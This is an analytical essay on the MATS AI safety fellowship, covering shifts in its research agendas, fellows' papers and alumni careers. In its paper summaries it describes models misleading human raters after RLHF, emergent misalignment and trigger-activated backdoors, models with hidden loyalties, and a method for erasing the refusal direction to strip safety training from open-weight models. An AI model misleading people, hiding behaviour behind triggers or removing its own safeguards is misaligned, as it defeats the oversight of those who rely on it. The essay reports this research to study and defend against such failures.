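MATS began as a training program in alignment theory. By Winter 2024-25, more than three-quarters of its fellows were in streams on interpretability, evaluations, oversight or control, where most of the work is experimental. Readers can trace this change from cohort to cohort in the published mentor lists, although the lists become less detailed as the program grows.

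### Mostly theory, 2021 to early 2023

Hubinger was the only mentor in the 2021 trial, so participants studied his subject, the risk that training gives a model goals of its own. One worry was that such a model might behave well until it had a chance to act on those goals. At the time, researchers had few models capable enough to test these ideas on.

The six mentors in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* brought in other kinds of theory. John Wentworth worked on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. One of his questions was whether very different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organized. If so, it might be easier to direct an AI toward what people care about. Stuart Armstrong worked on value learning, or how a machine could infer what people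 want from their behavior, even though people often act against their own interests.

Beth Barnes worked on evaluations. An evaluator might give a model access to a computer and test whether the model can copy itself to another machine. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right instructions. Leo Gao and Alex Gray, the other two new mentors, are harder to assign to one agenda.

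Theory was most dominant in Winter 2022-23, when about 11 of the 17 mentors listed in *SERI MATS Program* worked mainly on the theory of agents, broadly defined. Jesse Clifton and Andrew Critch studied how AI systems could avoid destructive conflict with one another. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope worked on shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent many situation-dependent drives rather than a single goal.

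Neel Nanda was also a mentor in that cohort, the first on the lists who was known mainly for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher in this area might find the parts of a model that let it repeat a name from earlier in a sentence, then switch them off to check that it loses the ability.

*SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* listed six new mentors, none of whom worked mainly on the theory of agents. Eight of the 17 winter mentors were gone, including six theorists. Lee Sharkey joined Nanda in interpretability. Jeffrey Ladish studied how attackers could use AI for hacking, which is part of AI security, a field that also covers protecting AI models from theft and tampering. Janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis explored how people could use language models to extend their thinking.

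Another newcomer, Ethan Perez, worked partly on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems when their work is too difficult or plentiful for people to check unaided. In one proposal, two models debate a question in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone can still recognize a bad argument when an opponent points out the flaw.

### Interpretability at its peak

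In Winter 2023-24, interpretability featured in 52% of the fellows' final talks, and mechanistic interpretability alone in 37%, according to Rocket and colleagues. Nanda's ten fellows account for some of this, but 16 of the 23 mentors were also new, and about half of those 16 worked on interpretability or something close to it.

The table sorts mentors into the five tracks MATS used in Winter 2024-25. MATS defined "agency" as work on how ideal agents behave, interact and can be aligned with one another, including agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory. In the four earlier cohorts, each mentor appears once, under the subject of their best-known work at the time. A question mark means another row would fit nearly as well. Mentors who fit none of the tracks, or several equally well, are under "Other or mixed". The last column is MATS's own count, from *MATS mentor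 selection*.

| Subject | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022-23 | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 | Winter 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2: Armstrong, Wentworth | 11: Armstrong, Clifton, Critch, Gorman, Hebbar?, Kosoy, Krakovna?, Pope, Soares, Turner?, Wentworth | 5: Clifton, Hebbar?, Krakovna?, Turner?, Wentworth | 4: Clifton, Kosoy, Oesterheld, Ward? | 6 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 1: Nanda | 2: Nanda, Sharkey | 10: Casper?, Garriga Alonso, Hoogland, Jenner?, Murfet, Nanda, Rumbelow, Sharkey, Turner?, Zou? | 7 |
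| Evaluations | 1: Barnes | 2: Barnes, Evans | 2: Evans, Ladish | 2: Ladish, Scheurer | 8 |
| Oversight and control | 0 | 0 | 1: Perez? | 5: Feng, Lindner?, Michael, Rein, Stickland | 11 |
| Governance and strategy | 0 | 0 | 1: Kokotajlo? | 0 | 6 |
| Other or mixed | 3: Gao, Gray, Hubinger | 3: Hendrycks, Hubinger, Ngo | 4: Dupuis, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Janus | 2: Dalrymple, Hubinger | Not used |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 15 | 23 | 38 |

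Turner, for example, is hard to classify. MATS's definition puts shard theory under agency, but his fellows in Winter 2022-23 also studied the internals of a network trained to solve mazes. This led to work on steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by adding numbers to its internal activity. By the following winter, he seems to fit better under interpretability. MATS itself called its division of mentors into empirical and theoretical researchers somewhat subjective, and some mentors fit neither group.

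The number of mentors working on agency fell from 11 of 17 to 4 of 23 in a year, or from 8 to 3 without the doubtful cases, so the decline is clear either way. Interpretability also clearly rose, but the size of the rise is less certain because four of the ten mentors listed under it for Winter 2023-24 are doubtful cases.

The count also depends on which list of mentors is used. One version of MATS's call for Winter 2023-24 named 17 mentors, of whom only Clifton belongs under agency. Another version added Vanessa Kosoy, Caspar Oesterheld and Francis Rhys Ward, who are in the agency row, and Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who use mathematics to study how a network's structure develops during training. A count based on the shorter version would make theory look nearly absent. The table uses the final list of 23, which adds four more people but leaves out Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Owain Evans,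 who were in both versions of the call.

### Control, evaluations and governance

After Winter 2023-24, MATS decided it had too much mechanistic interpretability. Rocket and colleagues announced that the next cohort would devote a smaller share of its research to interpretability and more to evaluations, scalable oversight and AI control.

Control researchers plan for the possibility that a model is working against the people who use it. They look for permissions, monitoring and human checks that would stop such a model from doing serious harm, rather than trying to give it better goals. For example, a weaker, trusted model might review everything a stronger one does and send suspicious actions to a person.

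MATS also decided to try governance research. It had focused on technical research until then, although fellows had occasionally built demonstrations of dangerous abilities for policymakers. MATS thought technical governance would suit it especially well. This is policy research that needs technical knowledge, such as working out how an inspector could verify how much computing power a company had used to train a model. MATS planned to have at least two technical governance mentors in Summer 2024 and use the results to decide whether to continue. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* described that cohort's 40 mentors as the program's broadest selection yet.

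By Winter 2024-25, the portfolio had changed largely as MATS intended. Governance had six mentors and eight fellows. Oversight and control had become the largest track, with 24 of the 77 fellows, followed by interpretability with 18, evaluations with 17 and agency with 10.

Interpretability shrank because MATS turned down most of the people who applied to mentor in it. The track had the most mentor applicants, but MATS accepted only 7 of 24, or 29%, compared with 50% in the other four tracks combined. Those 7 mentors had an average of 2.6 fellows each, more than mentors in any other track.

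### Broader tracks in 2025 and 2026

MATS's later tracks are harder to compare with these. *MATS fellow selection* lists the application tracks for Summer 2026 as Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory and Compute Infrastructure. Interpretability, evaluations and control all fell within Empirical, so the track names alone can't show whether one of these areas grew at another's expense.

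The same analysis found that interpretability streams favored applicants with strong mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. Shifting places in the program from interpretability to control therefore probably changes who gets into MATS as well as what they study.

One stream on the MATS page for Summer 2026 builds realistic tests of how well AI can defend computer systems. Another, on control, studies how to stop an AI from corrupting the data used to train other models, and whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior. The megastream covers control, oversight, security and model internals. It also covers model organisms and model welfare, which do not fit the older tracks. Model organisms are models deliberately trained to have some flaw so that researchers can examine it.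 Researchers in model welfare study whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure their progress with experiments. Nanda's stream for Summer 2026 follows this approach, and fellows may read and edit a model's written reasoning if that works better than examining its internals. Their projects can include detecting deception or preventing a model from realizing that it is being tested. In 2023, many people would have called some of this work evaluations rather than interpretability.

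MATS added a Biosecurity track for Autumn 2026. It focuses on preventing AI from contributing to a biological catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. MATS already welcomed policy applicants with a background in biosecurity, but a separate track makes it easier to recruit biologists and choose mentors who can judge their work.

Founding & Field-Building, also new that autumn, is for people who want to start AI safety projects or organizations. It isn't a research agenda, since one fellow might start an interpretability company and another a training course. It probably overlaps with the Residency's Incubation track, though that track is for more experienced people.

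Some agendas also began or took shape within MATS. Its call for Winter 2024-25 listed six that fellows had helped develop, including activation engineering, the method behind steering vectors, and externalized reasoning oversight, which requires a model to reason in text that people or other models can check. Fellows had also worked on Wentworth's idea about shared concepts and on testing whether a model understands its own situation. For Summer 2025, MATS added gradient routing, a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. The mentors may have had most of the original ideas, but fellows helped develop agendas that were still unfinished.

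### Garg's comparison of four programs

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a post by Pranjal Garg dated December 2, 2026, tries to map what fellowships were offering. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, then labeled each with research themes. Garg reasoned that every project is a senior researcher's bet on what newcomers should learn, so the whole collection would indicate the field's priorities.

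This approach is useful because it is more detailed than the broad tracks MATS now uses. But a large stream, such as Nanda's or the megastream, may contain many projects, so counting it as one entry alongside single projects would understate the agendas it supports. Public lists also describe the projects mentors offer, which may differ from what fellows end up doing, since in many streams fellows choose or reshape the project after they arrive. Totals for all four programs combined would be even less informative about MATS, unless the other three had a similar mix of research.

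### Why the mix changed

MATS's own decisions are the best-supported explanation for the shift in research topics after early 2024. MATS announced that it would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability, then turned down most of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. It also said it would add governance and did so.

MATS planned its cut to interpretability in the first half of 2024 because, it said, the field was overrepresented. Disappointment with the research was probably not the reason, since most of it came later. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* dates the field's breakthrough to 2023, when researchers learned to break a network's activity into features. Confidence fell in 2024 and 2025, as different teams got different features from the same model and using them for tasks such as lie detection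 generally worked no better than simpler methods. The disappointment fits the later change in Nanda's stream much better.

The availability of mentors better explains the changes before 2024. MATS had turned away almost no mentors by 2023, so the early lists mostly reflect whom the organizers asked and who agreed. Theory fell sharply that summer because some mentors left and others joined. It is less clear why they left. Mentors had other demands on their time, and in Winter 2023-24 the Berkeley workspace Constellation was running two programs of its own, including the Astra Fellowship. These programs may have drawn away some potential MATS mentors, but there is no direct evidence that they changed the balance of subjects.

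Mentors' employers may also have influenced what the streams studied. A researcher at an AI company can study its most advanced models and has good reason to work on problems the company will face soon. For Winter 2024-25, MATS named Redwood Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first among its mentors' organizations. For Summer 2025, it also named OpenAI, the policy groups GovAI and RAND, and the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. The new names fit the growth of governance and strategy. But MATS wrote these lists to attract applicants, and both ended with "and more", so they don't show how many mentors came from each employer. The megastream is better evidence of an employer's influence, because Anthropic ran the session at which researchers pitched projects to the fellows.

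Funders could influence the mix because their opinion of the mentors affected how many fellows MATS could take, but it is unclear which way they pushed it. MATS's advisors for Winter 2024-25 also included people from grantmaking organizations. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that MATS has lately made these choices without its main funder, but MATS may still have been influenced by what it knew the funder liked. Without records of which mentors a funder supported or opposed, this explanation remains a guess.

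More capable models almost certainly encouraged experimental work. For example, a project on whether a model recognizes a safety test needs a model that can sometimes recognize one. Nanda gives this kind of reason when he tells applicants that he chooses problems he can usefully study on today's models. For other mentors, this reason is inferred from the subjects they chose. Better models also explain the growth of control and evaluations better than the growth of interpretability in 2023, since much of that interpretability work used small models.

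### Has theory lost too much ground?

Judging by the table, theory appears to have lost ground. MATS began with theory, and most of its mentors were still theorists in Winter 2022-23, but two years later the agency track had 16% of mentors and 13% of fellows. By 2026, Theory was one of seven tracks, and the program's name no longer included the word.

This would be a mistake if experiments on today's models are a poor guide to much more capable ones. A method that catches a current model lying might fail against a model that understands the method. Theorists look for conclusions that would hold for any sufficiently capable agent, however its developers built it. Experimental researchers can also find work at companies, but few employers want someone to spend years on a mathematical definition of trust, so perhaps nobody will support theorists if programs like MATS don't.

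MATS's own reasons for supporting many agendas strengthen this argument. Rocket and colleagues noted that a mentor's value depends on who else is in the program. In the earlier example of 17 agendas that all relied on one assumption, the chance of at least one success was about 48.9%. Suppose these agendas are experimental and assume that findings about current models will carry over to future ones. Adding an eighteenth experimental agenda, with a 10% overall chance of success, raises the total to only 49.1%. Adding a theoretical agenda that does not need the assumption raises it to 51.4%, an increase about 11 times as large, even though that agenda has just a 5% chance of success.

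These numbers are invented, and people who favor experiments would dispute several of them. They might think a theoretical agenda's chance of success is far below 5%, because theorists can work for years without any test that would reveal a mistake. But in this example, the eighteenth experimental agenda would be the better choice only if that chance were below about 0.4%. They could more plausibly deny that all experimental agendas depend on the same assumption. Control research, for instance, may be useful even if it works only for the next few generations of AI, especially if those systems then help with later safety research.

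Researchers can also now use experiments to study some questions that used to be purely theoretical. In 2021, Hubinger's participants could only argue about whether a model might conceal its goals. By Summer 2026, he was one of the researchers pitching projects in a stream where fellows could train a model to do this and then test ways of detecting it. Having fewer people work on theory is not much of a loss if experiments answer the same questions better. But experiments don't help with questions about systems that nobody can build yet, which are mostly what agent foundations researchers study.

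Nearly all of theory's decline in the table came before 2024. The number of agency mentors then rose from four to six, while their share stayed about the same. For Summer 2025, MATS added Clifton and Oesterheld to its advisors, who had previously included only one person working on agent foundations. In Summer 2026, Abram Demski offered a stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He told applicants that their suitability was roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, wanted mathematicians to work on a theory of how neural networks produce their behavior. That work could count as either theory or interpretability, so the agency figures probably understate how much theoretical research the fellows do.

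Theory's share of the program has clearly shrunk, but it is much less clear that the total amount of theory research has. I think the portfolio argument still favors adding a few more theoretical mentors, provided that experts think the mentors' ideas have a realistic chance of working. MATS had enough applicants to do this in Winter 2024-25, when 15 people applied to mentor in the agency track and it turned down nine.

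## What fellows have published, 2022 to 2026

By September 2026, MATS said its fellows had contributed to more than 220 papers, with over 19,000 citations in total. In its call for the Summer 2026 cohort, around the start of 2026, MATS had claimed just over 150 papers and 7,400 citations. Eric Dhan of MATS put the citation count at 7,800 in a mailing-list notice from the same round.

| Date | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper | h-index |
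|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 49 | 37 |
| August 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 79 | |
| September 2026 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 86 | 59 |

MATS doesn't update all its pages together, and in November its home page showed the lower August totals again. Citations have also grown surprisingly fast since January. The 70 or so new papers can't explain much of the growth, since they would have needed about 166 citations each within months to account for it. Most of the increase probably came from older papers, either because researchers kept citing them or because MATS added some to its list.

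An h-index of 59 means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each and the rest have at most 59. So about 161 of the 220 papers, or 73%, fall well below the mean of 86. Even if each of these had 59 citations, they would total only about 9,500, which leaves at least about half of all citations to the top 59 papers.

The real distribution is more uneven than this minimum. The next table covers 13 of the papers on MATS's *Summer 2023* page and 30 of those it lists for Summer 2024. The counts for the 2023 papers seem to date from August 2026, and those for the 2024 papers from December 2025.

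| Cohort | Papers | Citations | Mean | Median | Most-cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 13 | 3,214 | 247 | 123 | 1,062 |
| Summer 2024 | 30 | 1,117 | 37 | 17.5 | 389 |

Two papers have 62% of the Summer 2023 citations. One is about sparse autoencoders, and the other, *Representation Engineering*, is about reading and controlling concepts inside a model. Together they have nearly 2,000 citations, about 12% of the total MATS claimed for all its papers that August. A new cohort could do excellent work and still lower the mean, because its papers would be recent and few cohorts produce a paper with 1,000 citations.

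Citations measure attention, and some of that attention is critical. Researchers who find that a method doesn't work cite the paper that introduced it.

### What counts as a MATS paper

MATS's research page lists work that has "emerged from the MATS program". Each entry lists all the authors and identifies the fellows among them. One fellow seems to be enough for a work to be included. RE-Bench, a test of how well AI agents do machine learning research, has one named fellow among 23 authors. The WMDP Benchmark, a set of 3,668 questions about dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge, has one among 57.

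MATS doesn't label fellows consistently. Shashwat Goel is an author of both *Representation Engineering* and the WMDP paper, but MATS names him as a fellow only on the first. It names Alex Cloud as a fellow on a paper it dates to December 2026, but not on one from October. MATS may intend to credit people only for work they did during the program. That would explain why its entry for a 2026 paper leaves out two coauthors who were fellows years earlier, but it is hard to reconcile with Cloud's entries.

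Fellows were first authors of nine of the 13 Summer 2023 papers and 24 of the 30 from Summer 2024. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work.

One way to estimate the fellows' share of the citations is to divide each paper's citations equally among its authors. If paper *i* has *c* citations, *a* authors and *f* fellows, the fellows' share is

Σ *c*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ

Splitting each paper's citations equally among its authors credits fellows with about 600 of the 3,214 citations to the 13 Summer 2023 papers, or 19%. This gives first authors too little credit, since they do more than the twentieth name on a long list. Counting only the papers that fellows led gives 50%. Neither figure is right, but both are far below the 100% that a casual reader would infer from MATS's total.

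Mentors and their employers also claim the work. Anthropic presents *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) as its own research, while MATS claims it through Meg Tong, one of its 19 authors. Both claims are fair, but the paper's citations count toward both organizations' records, so adding the records together would count them twice. Authorship also doesn't show how many of these papers would have existed without MATS.

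### Finding features inside a model

The most-cited paper in the Summer 2023 group looked at why one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A layer's activation *x* would then be roughly

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

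where each *d* is a direction, each *f* is the strength of that feature, and *m* is larger than the number of neurons.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) looked for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which Kissane and Krzyzanowski later applied to attention layers. An automated scoring method rated the resulting features as easier to interpret than those from other techniques. The team then tested whether the features caused a model's behavior on a task where it has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The features let them locate the cause of the model's answer more precisely than earlier methods did.

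MATS names only one of the five authors, Hoagy Cunningham, as a fellow. He is listed first on MATS's site, which dates the paper to September 2023, but second in the 2024 version from the International Conference on Learning Representations.

Other fellows soon took up sparse autoencoders, and eight of the 30 Summer 2024 papers use them or try to improve them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features that track whether a model recognizes a person or a film. By changing these features, they could make a model either refuse to answer questions about someone it recognized or invent facts about someone it didn't.

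Other results were less encouraging. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove biological knowledge by suppressing the relevant features. When they targeted several topics at once, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues then questioned whether the features were a model's basic units. They moved features between autoencoders of different sizes and found that the smaller ones were missing information. They also trained autoencoders on the features themselves and concluded that the features could be broken down further. The eight authors included three fellows and Lee Sharkey, the last author of the original paper.

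An MIT thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, compared simple classifiers trained on these features with classifiers trained on the model's original activations, and reported negative results for the features. So the 2023 paper gave researchers a useful way to explore a model, but not the complete list of parts that some had hoped for. Fellows did much of the correcting, which is a point in the program's favor, even though citations to the correction and to the original claim count the same.

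### Steering a model, and removing its refusals

Another group used directions to change what a model does. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote something else:

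*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*_Love − *h*_Hate)

Here *h* is the normal activation and *c* sets the strength of the push. The method needs no training, only one pair of prompts. At the time, it gave the best results on turning negative text positive and on reducing toxic language, without harming performance on unrelated tasks. Three of the seven authors were fellows.

Nina Panickssery, a Summer 2023 fellow, worked on a related method with Hubinger as her mentor. MATS says her paper *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* came out of the program. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

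She was also a coauthor of the most-cited paper in the Summer 2024 group, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In it, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one they found a single direction, *r*, that controlled whether the model refused a request. If *r* has length 1, they could erase it from an activation with

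*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) showed that, in each chat model tested, one direction in the model's internal activations controls whether it refuses a request. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and took away little of their other ability. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Two of the paper's seven authors were MATS fellows.

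This result shows how shallow safety training was in those models, and it gives anyone who can download a model's weights a way to remove that training. Two years later a fellow, Aashiq Muhamed, worked on a defense with Diab and Smith. In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), they planted a strong false signal in the model so that an attacker would find and erase the wrong direction. The standard attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time across six families of models. Attackers who adapted to the defense did much better, with a worst-case success rate of 65% on one Llama 3 model, compared with 58% against defenses that need extra training. The decoy took 30 to 450 times fewer resources to set up than those defenses, so it is an easy way to hinder careless attackers, though it gives little protection against determined ones.

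### Judging a more knowledgeable AI

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the proposal to supervise AI through debate. Two strong models had the information needed to answer a question, and each argued for a different answer. A judge without that information then chose between the answers.

| Judge | Without debate | With debate |
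|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 48% correct | 76% correct |
| Human | 60% correct | 88% correct |

The weaker model had been choosing between two possible answers no better than chance. The team also found that making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. John Hughes and Dan Valentine, two of the ten authors, were fellows under Ethan Perez. Valentine says on MATS's home page that Perez got them access to more models and computing power, and introduced them to people who became collaborators. MATS lists the paper under Summer 2023, but on its Summer 2024 page it also claims contributions to a debate paper that won a best-paper award that year. The two are almost certainly the same paper.

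*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a Summer 2024 project by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The training made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer. After the training, their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

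Perez and Akbir Khan co-wrote both papers, and the results are compatible. A persuasive model in a debate faces an opponent with the same information and a reason to point out its errors. In the RLHF experiment, a hurried person had to find the errors alone. If that explains the difference, debate depends on whether the honest side can expose a lie in terms the judge can follow. The debate experiment tested judges who lacked information. Supervising a much more capable AI might be harder, because a judge could have all the information and still not understand it.

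### Bad behavior that spreads

In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that, to their surprise, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. The models sometimes said AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or deceived people. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

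In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misbehavior did not appear. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the models seem to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code. The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a trigger. Those models misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested them without knowing the trigger could conclude they were safe.

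Daniel Tan was the only fellow among the eight authors. They left a full explanation of emergent misalignment as an open problem. MATS now counts the topic among the research agendas its fellows helped develop.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), by Chen, Lee and colleagues, examines whether developers could predict the problem. The team asked models to read a set of training data and estimate the chance that it would make another model more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way. They built more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Leading models did poorly when simply asked, but did well above chance when the team combined a model's rating of the data with how common the failure was and how prone the target model already was to it.

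The team then used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data. This usually improved models' scores on multiple-choice tests of alignment, but it was unclear whether it helped in open-ended conversation, which is how people mostly use them. The listed fellow, John Chen, appears to be the first author, Chen Yueh-Han.

### Catching hidden computing with a power meter

Two papers from October 2026 are about enforcing agreements between governments rather than changing a model. In one, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham asked what an inspector could learn from the electricity a group of AI chips uses. Two of the three, Kimpson and Graham, were fellows.

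In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham defined β as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. An inspector wants β close to zero. Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave 1.16 in the worst case, a very weak limit, and they showed that a cheating operator could hide at least 0.41 of declared capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 when the inspector had several extra capabilities, such as rerunning the declared work.

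Their second paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, sounds much more hopeful. Training repeats the same cycle of computation many times, so its power use has a rhythm. On simulated data, their detector caught at least 96% of training runs that an operator didn't try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only drastically varying the amount of computation in each cycle was effective. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way also took 93% to 267% more computing power.

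These findings are consistent because they address different questions. A meter may show that someone is training a model without showing how much other work the chips are doing. A treaty that bans large training runs would need evidence of training, while one that caps total computation would need a measure of all the work the chips do. The detection rates so far come from simulations, so a trial in a working data center could produce different ones.

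### Work that paper counts miss

Some of the program's output never becomes a paper. Thomas Larsen wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety while he was a fellow, and Marius Hobbhahn published several interpretability posts on LessWrong. Jesse Hoogland helped organize two conferences that led to a new research agenda on how a network's structure develops during training. Later papers by people who attended may not cite the conferences.

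MATS lists a website with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI might surpass people at various tasks. Two of its four authors were fellows. MATS also lists an essay about how society could share wealth if AI replaced most human labor. The citation total doesn't measure how many people used the forecast or changed their minds because of the essay.

Software and datasets are a middle case, since researchers often publish a paper to go with them. The paper for *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toolkit for testing sparse autoencoders on artificial data, had no citations when MATS listed it, though people could still have been using the toolkit. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, came with 56 models that have hidden flaws, such as secret loyalty to a country. Other researchers can test their own methods on these models. In the team's tests, an AI investigator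 was most successful with tools that only prompt the model and read its replies, although tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped. This is more evidence against the idea that finding features would make hidden behavior easy to spot.

Some projects end with no publication. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the same unsigned analysis as *Where do MATS alumni go?*, uses a tracker of alumni papers. About two years after Summer 2024, the tracker showed no paper for 18 of the 75 people listed under that cohort or its extension. Some of them may have written forum posts, started organizations or done confidential work, and others probably pursued an idea that failed.

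Publishing a failed idea can save other researchers from trying it. One Summer 2024 team did this in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues made images that tricked one model into answering harmful requests, then tried them on others from a set of more than 40. The images almost never worked on a second model. Writing up a failure takes time that a fellow could spend on the next project, so a list of papers makes research look more successful than it was.

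### Whether a short program favors quick results

Fellows can test a model in ten to twelve weeks, but they can seldom develop a theory in that time. Those who need a publication to get a job also have reason to choose a project they can finish. Consistent with this, 20 of 22 works from 2026 on MATS's research page report experiments or measurements, and six of those introduce a benchmark or a framework for running tests. A benchmark suits a short program because a fellow can write the tasks, run the available models and report the scores without solving the problem the benchmark measures.

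These papers can still be useful. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave AI agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of only 1.2, but in 14 of 158 runs it sat idle after it seemed to have finished. A developer would want to know that, though a new model could make the exact figures out of date within months.

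Most fellows don't publish quickly. The tracker lists the following shares of people with at least one paper, apparently as of mid-2026. It counts each person in the last cohort they attended.

| Cohort | Main program only | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
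| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | |

Only 14% of the Winter 2026 fellows had a paper about six months after they could have begun publishing. Many were probably still in the extension. An alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 shows a similar delay. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a third of the 18 respondents who had reached the Summer 2025 extension reported a paper, compared with 63% in the later tracker. The comparison is rough because the survey covered fewer people, who chose whether to answer.

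In every cohort where some fellows did the extension and others didn't, those who did were more likely to have published, though selection probably explains part of the difference. The tracker also leaves out some fellows. It lists 51 of the 63 in the Winter 2023-24 cohort.

MATS has responded to the problem mainly by offering the extension and not requiring a paper before it. When it announced the Residency, MATS acknowledged that a summer is too short for some of the hardest problems, which it wrote often require "years of sustained, concentrated effort". But the Residency is small and meant for experienced researchers, so it doesn't help most fellows.

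MATS also influenced the mix of papers by choosing mostly mentors who do experiments. Their fellows would probably have written experimental papers even in a two-year program. A better test would compare fellows who had the same mentor but different amounts of time, or ask mentors which projects they had rejected because ten weeks was too short.

The extension gives fellows more time to finish a project, but they still have to choose it at the start and then persuade MATS that it is strong enough to continue. Most applicants succeed, so this pressure is not severe, and a mentor who understands a slow project can vouch for it. But an experiment that has already worked convinces a reviewer more easily than a theory that might take three years.

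## Where alumni work, from the 2024 survey to the latest figures

Most people leave MATS needing a job, a grant or a place in a doctoral program. MATS surveyed its alumni about their careers in 2024, and since 2025 it has advertised that 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. The 80% figure is probably based on more complete data, but MATS has explained the 2024 survey much more fully.

### The 2024 survey

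In early to mid-2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts, from the Winter 2021-22 trial to Summer 2023, what they had done since the program. The 72 people who replied made up 46% of those alumni, which implies a total of about 156. Adding up the cohorts gives a similar total of 154, with 31, 58 and 60 fellows in the three later cohorts and the five people Kidd remembers from the trial.

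Of the respondents, 49% worked or interned in alignment or control and 29% did alignment research independently, a total of 78%, or 56 people. One person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities.

These categories cover very different situations. One respondent was starting a doctorate at Oxford and continuing research from MATS, and another was co-founding a company. A third had just finished an introductory fellowship and was working on a project at AI Safety Camp. A fourth was a postdoc in an unrelated subject who thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS doesn't show which category each of them chose, so it is hard to tell how many of the 78% had a stable, paid job in the field.

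The 84 alumni who didn't reply are a bigger problem. If a share *r* of alumni answered, and a share *p* of those worked in alignment, then the true share *P* among all alumni must satisfy

*rp* ≤ *P* ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit assumes that none of the people who didn't answer worked in alignment, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. With a response rate *r* of 0.46 and a share *p* of 0.78 of respondents working in alignment, the true share was between 36% and 90%. If independent researchers aren't counted as working in alignment, the range is about 22% to 76%.

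Neither extreme is likely, but the true share was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey from the program that trained them for it. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to work in alignment, the overall share would be 57%.

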